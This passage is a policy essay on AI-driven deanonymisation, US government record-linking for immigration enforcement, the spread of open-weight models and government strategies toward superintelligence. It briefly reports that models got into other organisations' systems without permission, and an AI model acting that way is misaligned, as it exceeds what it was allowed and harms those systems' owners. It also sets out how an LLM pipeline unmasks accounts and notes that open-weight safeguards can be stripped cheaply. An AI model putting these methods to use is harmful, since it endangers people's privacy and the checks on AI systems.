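A second experiment ran in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for each person's. A language model summarised every account, and software turned the summaries into embeddings and picked the 100 closest to each profile. One model chose the best candidate, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. With the confidence cut-off set so that 99 per cent of the matches were right, the system found 45.1 per cent of the people. Embeddings alone found 4.4 per cent, and an older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 per cent. Most of the improvement came from models reasoning about the candidates.

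The system also worked fairly well with larger numbers of accounts. With accuracy set at 90 per cent, it found 68 per cent of people among 1,000 accounts and 55 per cent among 89,000. Extending the trend to 100 million accounts, far more than the team tested, gives about 27 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, someone who puts a LinkedIn address on their profile isn't trying very hard to hide. In a harder test, the team split the activity of 9,781 film fans on Reddit into two artificial accounts each, and had the system match them using only the films they discussed. At 99 per cent accuracy, it matched just 2.8 per cent. The system did much better with people who had written more. At 90 per cent accuracy, it matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48 per cent of those who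 had mentioned ten or more.

The accuracy figures also depend on every target having an account to find. If someone ran the LinkedIn search on 10,000 people of whom only 1,000 use Hacker News, the same rates would give 451 correct matches. The system would also name a wrong account for about 46 people, if it made mistakes as often for people without an account as for those with one. Accuracy would then drop from 99 per cent to about 91. It might drop further, since the best available candidate would always be wrong for the 9,000 people without an account.

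One test involved people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. The team's agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research, and named 11 of them. Nine of these identifications seem to be correct, although the team could only check them by hand.

The models mostly used clues that a good investigator would also notice, so the change is in the cost. At $1 to $4 per person, searching for a million people costs $1 million to $4 million, which a government or a large company can afford. If the price of a fixed AI task keeps falling fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same search would cost between $16,000 and $62,000 in three years, and a private detective could afford it.

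### Linking government records

Governments can build detailed profiles without unmasking anyone, because people give them their names. These records have mostly stayed separate because each agency holds its own files under its own rules. In the United States, *Executive Order 14243*, signed by President Trump in March 2025, set out to change that. It tells agencies to give officials chosen by the president or agency heads "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", and to allow agencies to share and combine them. It also calls for "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, even when another organisation stores the data. The Department of Labor was to get all unemployment and related payment records.

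The order's stated purpose is to find waste, fraud and abuse, and linking records is a good way to do this. For example, matching benefit payments against death records shows who is still collecting money for a dead relative. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the order isn't really about efficiency, goes against good data security and helps the government deport people while reducing their privacy.

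The results are easiest to see in immigration enforcement. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* describes an app that the data company Palantir has been developing for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The app maps people ICE might deport, shows a dossier on each, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and other government databases. Palantir also has a $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS, a broader AI platform for tracking immigrants' movements.

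Medicaid data is useful to ICE because people who avoid immigration officials still go to the doctor and tell their insurer where they live. ICE does not need to know their illnesses, so the sensitive field here was the address, although the 2015 writer's worry about medical records is usually taken to be about embarrassing diagnoses.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) points out that US agencies can also buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and do this for very large numbers of people. Amodei, who heads a company that makes the AI, is describing almost exactly what was predicted in 2015.

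### Why the tools keep spreading

These tools already work, their methods are public, and many people want them. More than a billion people use AI. The Fellegi–Sunter method is over fifty years old and runs on an ordinary computer. The account-matching system needs language models, but only ones that companies already sell. An international ban on training more powerful models might prevent superintelligence for decades and still leave all these tools available.

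Open-weight models make the spread particularly hard to reverse, because anyone can download the trained parameters and keep them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China reported that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose where it came from.

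The report gives ordinary examples of companies using Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, as IANS notes, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

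The committee compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment despite a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committee thinks the models will be harder to remove because inspectors can't see them, as they can a radio on a mast. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that, according to the report, removal is expected to take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

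That comparison is fair about tracing but less convincing about the cost of replacement. A company can replace a model without sending workers up cell towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, which is inconvenient but manageable. The chairs also want the government to support American alternatives, so they have a reason to present dependence on China as severe. The release itself, however, can't be undone, because the files would still be on computers around the world even if every American company deleted its copies.

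The committee's evidence on cyberattacks suggests that AI capabilities can spread within months. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. That American model had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model may have safeguards, but the committee says anyone can remove them with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Other capabilities may take longer to spread, or may never reach open-weight models.

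Governments and developers can still slow the release of new models. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If it did, the best open-weight models might stop improving for a while. Existing models would keep working, and they can already transcribe a call or summarise a person's posts well enough to be useful.

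So the near certainty applies to abilities that exist now, and mostly to software. A large surveillance system also needs cameras, staff and, most importantly, data. A small company can download a face recognition model in minutes, but that doesn't give it access to the government's 1.2 billion face images.

### Who may link what

That gives lawmakers and courts a lot of influence over how people use these tools, even if they can do little about who has them. Tax data is the clearest example. On 8 September 2026, a US appeals court upheld a ban on an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) policy of sharing thousands of taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The court found that the arrangement probably broke the law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE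 Data Sharing*. The president's order on data sharing did not help the government much, since most of its instructions apply only as far as the law allows, and an executive order can override an agency's guidance but not an act of Congress.

The tax case also involved careless matching. *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful* (lamplighter, 2026) relays a Courthouse News report that a judge had earlier found that the IRS broke the law more than 40,000 times, and that the IRS gave out addresses even when ICE had entered random numbers as the postcode. A made-up postcode can't help show that two records concern the same person, so requests like these removed one of the main protections against handing over a stranger's address.

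Legal limits are harder to enforce once data has been shared. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, allowed health officials to give ICE a few details, such as addresses and birth dates, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. In January the officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally, and ICE passed it on to Palantir. The judge paused the sharing in May, and ICE was supposed to delete the file, but the health officials then sent it again by accident. ICE deleted that copy, but a wider search a day later found that half a dozen of its users still had the January version.

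An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that every version of the file was gone. Palantir says it has purged its copy. This is a milder form of the problem with open-weight models, because deleting a file that a few hundred government employees could have copied is at least possible, and a judge can question the people responsible. But a deletion order can't undo what somebody has already learned from the file, such as an address.

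The court order still revealed the mistake, stopped the sharing for a time, and gave the states grounds to oppose the government's request for more data. In April the judge had warned that officials would lose the right to use the information if they could not be careful enough with it. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he has since ordered the two sides to agree on the scope of his injunction, because he was unsure how it should apply to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation.

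Other rules allow the linking but limit how it may be used. The Department of Homeland Security's most recent known policy, quoted in a letter organised by the privacy group EPIC (2025), forbids officers from using a face match as the "sole basis" for enforcement. When a search returns dozens of strangers, that rule matters more than any small improvement in the software. According to the letter, however, ICE treats a match from Mobile Fortify as definitive proof of a person's immigration status. EPIC also says that the app keeps data on everyone it scans, including citizens, for 15 years, and that nobody can opt out.

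ELITE's confidence scores raise a similar issue, because American judges require specific facts about an individual before they approve a search warrant. Biometric Update argues that a likelihood score alone does not show that a person is at an address. An 82 per cent match might be a sensible reason to check further, but if agents raided a hundred homes on that basis, they should expect about eighteen to be the wrong address.

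Companies that supply AI can also limit how it is used, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether they should. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

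According to Zeale, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that the department would never conduct mass domestic surveillance because it is already illegal. If so, Anthropic's condition would not restrict the Pentagon any further. But Amodei was partly concerned about surveillance that is still legal, such as buying location data and having AI assemble it, so he and Michael may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in court, and their brief (ACLU and CDT, 2026) describes how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

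The courts have so far disagreed with each other. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, reasoning that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge thought a contractor that is open about its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law was written for. Both rulings were in effect at the end of September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider.

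Even if Anthropic wins, its refusal will have a limited effect, because the Pentagon could analyse the same data with a competitor's model or an open-weight one. One company's refusal is most effective while its model is much better than the alternatives, and for linking records that advantage is already small. A law requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying such data would apply whichever model they used.

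## What do governments do if they assume superintelligence cannot be stopped?

Governments can try to build superintelligence first, threaten to sabotage anyone who tries, or prepare society for its arrival. The assumption alone doesn't determine which option is best. Building it first makes sense only if winning brings a lasting advantage, threatening sabotage only if sabotage works, and preparing only if plans made now will still be useful later. US policy since 2025 looks most like the first option, but it rests far more on rivalry with China than on a belief that superintelligence is inevitable.

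### Getting there first

The best-known case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Huge numbers of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and superintelligence would soon follow. Its owner would have an overwhelming military advantage, much as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Aschenbrenner did not expect China to stay out of the race or keep to a treaty, so he argued that the United States and its allies had to build superintelligence first.

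Many of his proposals follow from the fear that China would steal AI technology it could not develop itself. He wants AI companies to protect their models and research secrets as closely as military secrets, and he wants the largest data centres to be in the United States or allied democracies. He argues that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have to run the last stage of development itself, as a national project. Once its lead was secure, it could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build their own superintelligence.

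The US government has adopted a little of this. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs defence and intelligence officials to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But private companies still build the leading models.

Besides endangering everyone, a race for the lead has a more practical problem. The lead is supposed to give the leader time for caution, but it makes nobody safer unless the leader uses that time, and a leader that isn't sure how close its rival is will always have a reason to put off using it. Aschenbrenner would reply that two countries running level have no spare time to use. That is true, but it doesn't show that a government with a lead would use it for caution. In May 2026, President Trump turned down a small chance for the US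 government to do so.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against a national project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. The three expect that China would notice an American project of that size and try to stop it, first by spying on it, then by sabotaging it, and that it might eventually bomb it.

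They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It is supposed to work like this:

- A rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival, whether the rival used it to dominate others or lost control of it.
- A country that discovers such a project therefore has a strong reason to stop it before it succeeds.
- It also has the means. Insiders can corrupt a training run, hackers can damage the power supply or cooling, and missiles can destroy the building.
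- Every government knows that its rivals think this way, so none of them makes the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already in this position, and they want to make it more stable. Governments would spell out which actions will provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals verify more of what they are doing. The three also want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, partly by tracking advanced chips as they track uranium, and to compete in less dangerous ways, such as making more chips at home.

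This strategy doesn't really assume that superintelligence is unpreventable. It assumes that governments won't agree to stop, but can stop one another by force.

Deterrence by sabotage is harder than nuclear deterrence because the punishment is much milder. Suppose a government expects to gain G if its project succeeds and lose L if a rival stops it by force. It should hold back only if the chance of being stopped is above G/(G + L). If success is worth 10 and a nuclear attack would mean a loss of 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of attack is enough to deter the government. If it would lose only a data centre worth 5, the chance has to be at least 67 per cent.

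To wreck the project, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to attack, and do enough damage. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of going right once the previous one has, the attack succeeds only 51 per cent of the time, and the government should go ahead. All three chances would have to be about 87 per cent to deter it. (The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two kinds of deterrence is very large on any plausible numbers.)

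Noticing a rival's bid for superintelligence in time may be the hardest step. Unlike a missile launch, AI research has no obvious moment at which it becomes such a bid. Even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic, could not say precisely how much the company's progress had sped up. Foreign spies would have to judge the same thing with much less access, and a mistake could start a war over an ordinary product.

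Damage to a data centre may not last, because a company can restart training from a copy stored elsewhere, and as algorithms improve, the next attempt needs fewer chips. A government also might not dare to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear war makes an attack more dangerous for the target, which should help deterrence, but it also makes the threat to attack harder to believe.

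Supporters of deterrence through sabotage can argue that sabotage costs very little compared with a data centre, that saboteurs can strike repeatedly, and that no government can be sure it has found every spy. Cyberattacks are also getting easier to automate. Ferren and Nguyen note in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that Google has documented state-aligned groups using frontier models in cyberattacks. These points make a decent case that sabotage could delay superintelligence, but they are much weaker evidence that fear of sabotage would keep anyone from trying to build it. Several American companies say openly that they are trying, and none has publicly reported that a foreign government wrecked a training run. Rivals may not think superintelligence is close yet, in which case the deterrent hasn't been tested.

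Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta, which develops frontier models. He recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (reported in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### Preparing society

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, focuses more on what people would have to decide than on who builds superintelligence first. It starts from the possibility that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a few years. During those years, people would have to make a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, which the paper calls "grand challenges". Some involve dangers, such as new weapons of mass destruction or a small group using AI to seize power. Others involve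 rules that nobody has needed before, such as what rights digital beings should have and who may claim resources in space.

Human institutions would not speed up as much as the technology. If a century of events happened in ten years, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Parliaments would still need months to pass a law, and courts years to interpret it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start now, by improving how governments make decisions, including with the help of AI, and by working on particular challenges before they become urgent.

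An obvious objection is that a superintelligence would handle these problems better than people can. If engineers make it do what people want, it can quickly work out the law of space mining, for example, and if they fail, that law will be irrelevant. On this view, the only preparation that matters is making AI safe.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that "all or nothing" view. Some of the challenges will arrive before superintelligence does, and the chance to address others will end early. For example, a rule against one person controlling every copy of a superintelligence has to exist before anyone gains that control, because that person could then block it. People also have to decide when to ask a superintelligence for advice and whether to trust that advice.

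This reply seems right for the distribution of power and for biological weapons. It is less convincing for digital rights or space, where people in 2026 may misjudge what the problems will be, and early rules could be worse than none. A legislature with limited time should probably spend it on who controls superintelligence.

Preparation also relies least on the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. A government could act on that chance by preparing, while also trying to delay such AI so that its institutions have more time to prepare. Racing and deterrence are much harder to combine, because a country that races is doing what its rivals threaten to punish.

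### "Winning the Race"

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* and three companion executive orders, according to A&O Shearman's *New AI Action Plan executive order* (2025). The plan sought American dominance in AI through measures including lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American AI to allies. That November the president launched the Genesis Mission, which will train scientific AI on federal research data. In December he ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. That order's stated policy was also to "sustain and enhance" American dominance, according to Taft's *Executive Order 14365*.

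These policies would make sense even if superintelligence were impossible. Governments have long wanted to lead in aircraft, drugs and chips without expecting any of them to change the world as radically as superintelligence might. Like Aschenbrenner's programme, the action plan describes a race against a rival, but he wanted a government project under military secrecy, while the plan is mostly meant to help private companies build and sell more.

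The order of June 2026 is a harder case because it introduced some oversight. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in real software. Trump was due to sign an order in May that would have given the government ninety days to review such models, but he cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he did not want to endanger that lead (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order he signed on 2 June cut the review period to thirty days.

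Under that order, companies may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to thirty days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency uses secret benchmarks to decide which models are covered. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury is supposed to help software makers find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Taking part is voluntary, and the White House stressed, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

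The CRS briefing lists several ways the review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or a month might be too short. For superintelligence, a larger gap is that the timing of the review depends on a planned release date, and a company that kept a model to itself and used it to do AI research would not have one. It is also hard to tell how well the review works. The framework was still confidential in September, when a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

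The change in the review period from ninety days to thirty is a small-scale test of Aschenbrenner's argument. Ninety days is about two-fifths of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average. But the review would have delayed releases, not training, so it would have reduced the lead by less than that. The government still judged the loss too great. A leader that won't give up a few weeks of commercial advantage to check models for hacking ability may not give up a year to make superintelligence safe, although the danger would also look much greater by then.

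### An accord with a December deadline

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. They monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. This includes making sure that models don't break into other people's systems.
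2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the faults.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December each would form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting.

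The auditors will start work up to a month before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow detailed rules that other people wrote and can lose their licences. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

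None of the four layers requires a company to stop training a model that fails its audit. But unlike the June order, the accord covers training, so it could catch a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release. It could also become a basis for stricter rules, because a government that later wanted to limit AI development would need people inside the companies who know what is going on there.

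### Is it inevitability, or China?

If China verifiably stopped pursuing superintelligence, a government worried about China could relax, but one that thought superintelligence was coming regardless would keep preparing for it. This difference is one way to tell the two positions apart.

By that test, the action plan is about China, and so was Trump's objection to the ninety-day review. In a television interview broadcast on 8 November, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position", and described President Xi as "all in", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Because his condition is about the country's rank, it leaves room for restraint if China accepts some too, which a belief that nobody can stop superintelligence would not.

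Ferren describes the June order as an attempt to get powerful hacking tools to defenders before attackers have them, which is useful only if attackers will get them eventually. The order therefore assumes that the spread of an existing ability is close to inevitable, and the evidence for that is much better than the evidence that superintelligence is inevitable. Accidents did much to bring about the accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

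The administration has also shown that it can stop things. The CRS briefing mentions that it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which is an odd thing to do if AI is unstoppable. (Suspending access to one model is of course far easier than stopping research everywhere.)

The Trump administration's rejection of global AI governance is one piece of evidence against the rivalry reading, because a government that cared only about China should at least be curious about a deal that limited both sides. US officials rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). At the United Nations in September, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted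 in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But he may expect to win, doubt that anyone could verify China's compliance, or dislike international bodies. He has rejected plenty of other international schemes unrelated to AI.

Ferren sees an unresolved disagreement inside the administration over whether to free AI companies to race, take control of AI for military purposes, or deal with the worst risks first. Supporters of all three approaches can agree on beating China, which may be why they give that as their reason in public.

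### One name for everything

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change makes it harder to tell whether a US document reflects a belief in superintelligence. Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, complaining that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

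The order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from existing federal law on AI. The definition covers any machine-based system that can, for goals set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That includes spam filters and the software that scores how likely an immigrant is to still live at an address.

The name change has little legal effect. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, says that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until somebody amends them. Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. On 2 October the government's AI.gov website used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence", but by 29 October it was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half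 went to projects with "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sixty days to draft a better definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the definition of AI in the statute. The draft was due on 28 November. There is no public report that he delivered it, but it was to go to the president first, so a draft may exist that no one outside the White House has seen. On 6 December Giella was still using the borrowed definition to explain the term.

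The order is only partly to blame for the vagueness. "Artificial intelligence" was already an ambitious name in 1955, and for seventy years it has covered everything from chess programs to chatbots. But a machine far beyond human ability had a separate name, "superintelligence", which the federal government now uses for all other AI as well.

The federal definition of Super Intelligence makes the claim of inevitability true by definition, because it covers technology that arrived decades ago and can't be uninvented. People used to that definition may not notice that the claim "superintelligence can't be stopped" is about a machine that doesn't exist. In *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, Thorne (2026) asked chatbots about the name change, and one replied that the new name can make a prediction "sound like a description of an existing reality". The new name could also have the opposite effect, since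 officials who have spent years calling spam filters superintelligent may pay little attention to warnings about actual superintelligence.

The two meanings would cause the most trouble in legislation. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. In the usual sense of the word, a ban would apply only to something nobody has built, but under the federal definition it would outlaw hospital software and weather forecasts. Representative Ted Lieu has promised that from 2027 Congress will use the new term only for models that have reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". That would keep the distinction in statutes, but agencies would then be carrying out laws that use the term differently from their own documents.

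## What do governments do if they assume superintelligence can be prevented?

Governments that think they can prevent superintelligence can outlaw it, limit developers' computing power, or agree with rival governments to do both. Campaigners and researchers have written detailed proposals, and two American lawmakers have drafted a ban, but no major government has adopted one. The proposals could plausibly delay superintelligence by years. Delaying it by decades would also require restricting research, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

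### Short forecasts, opposite policies

People who want to ban superintelligence often expect it about as soon as people who want to race for it. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to get there first, and MIRI, which wants to stop everyone, both wrote in 2024 that it could arrive within a few years. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, cites forecasts that gave AGI a 50 per cent chance within two to five years, yet calls superintelligence "far from inevitable". (Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.)

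They argue that superintelligence is possible and may be close, and that nobody knows how to control it. MIRI expects that building it with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. But building it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make or afford, so governments can stop it by controlling the chips.

Expecting superintelligence soon makes preventing it more urgent, but no less feasible. Aschenbrenner mainly doubts that an international agreement would hold, because he does not expect China to keep to it. Someone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to ban superintelligence, even if a ban would be easy.

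### Seventy-one thousand signatures

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry and Meghan, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among them and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

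That breadth is easier to achieve because the Statement leaves so much open. People can sign it whether they expect scientists to agree within three years or never. It doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how anyone would enforce the prohibition. If a "broad" consensus required nine in ten experts to agree, a minority of 11 per cent could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

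The institute's poll has a similar weakness. In it, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. TheZvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that only 5 per cent supported the status quo. Few people would say they want superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe, however, and the position mentions no costs, such as slower medical progress or the chance that China carries on. The result shows little enthusiasm for the present course, but it is much weaker evidence that Americans would support a treaty with foreign inspectors.

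### Two limits, a thousandfold apart

Aguirre and MIRI's technical governance team have each worked out what a ban might involve. Both proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, as a rough substitute for limiting its abilities. They do this because inspectors can count FLOP, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

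| | Future of Life Institute | Aguirre | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bars | Superintelligence | Superintelligence, and AGI without strong safety guarantees | Superintelligence and work that brings it closer |
| Largest training run | No figure | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Chip controls, liability and licences | Inspectors, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
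| When it ends | After scientific consensus and public buy-in | After scientific understanding and a global discussion | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

Aguirre set the cap of 10^27 FLOP above any training run known in March 2025, so it would have allowed the models of the time. A second cap, of 10^20 FLOP per second, would limit how fast a finished system can run. This is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of recent years. Chips could help enforce both caps by requiring a digital licence that expires after a certain amount of computing, or by connecting only to chips on an approved list.

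For systems below the caps, Aguirre relies on liability. The systems he most wants to prevent combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Their developers would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm their product does even if nobody can show they were careless. Executives could also be personally liable, in some cases criminally. A developer could avoid this by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow.

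Liability would probably push companies towards narrower products, but it is a poor defence against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and nobody can sue after human extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for large-scale risks and wants a regulator to license the most capable systems before anyone develops them.

The MIRI team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could keep running older models but use at most 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

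The draft also requires anyone who owns more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so somebody with that many unmonitored chips could break the main limit only very slowly.

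### What a violator would face

The United States and China would run the agreement together through a council, which other powers could later join. Each country would have 120 days to register its large chip clusters and move them into declared buildings. Inspectors could visit suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

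A country that persisted would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, other members could sabotage its data centres, seize its chips or bomb its facilities, and the rest would already have agreed not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters first.

The draft agreement has something in common with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's deterrence by sabotage, which requires spies to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence. The agreement's advantage is that spies would only have to find an oversized training run or an undeclared building full of chips, which is much easier to recognise and prove.

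However, the inspection rules are weaker than they look. The council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, and its first two members, the United States and China, are the countries most able to cheat. Either could block an inspection of its own sites. Refusing would look suspicious, and each country could still spy on the other. But neither could easily threaten to bomb the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons. Members could coerce smaller countries into complying, but the agreement between the United States and China would depend on both continuing to want it.

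The MIRI team concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for these measures, and proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency. The heads of some companies say they would accept restraint if it were mutual. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, notes that Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing, which is how a player in an assurance game would answer.

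### A bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In March 2026 he had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The Senate sent it to a committee. In September he and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

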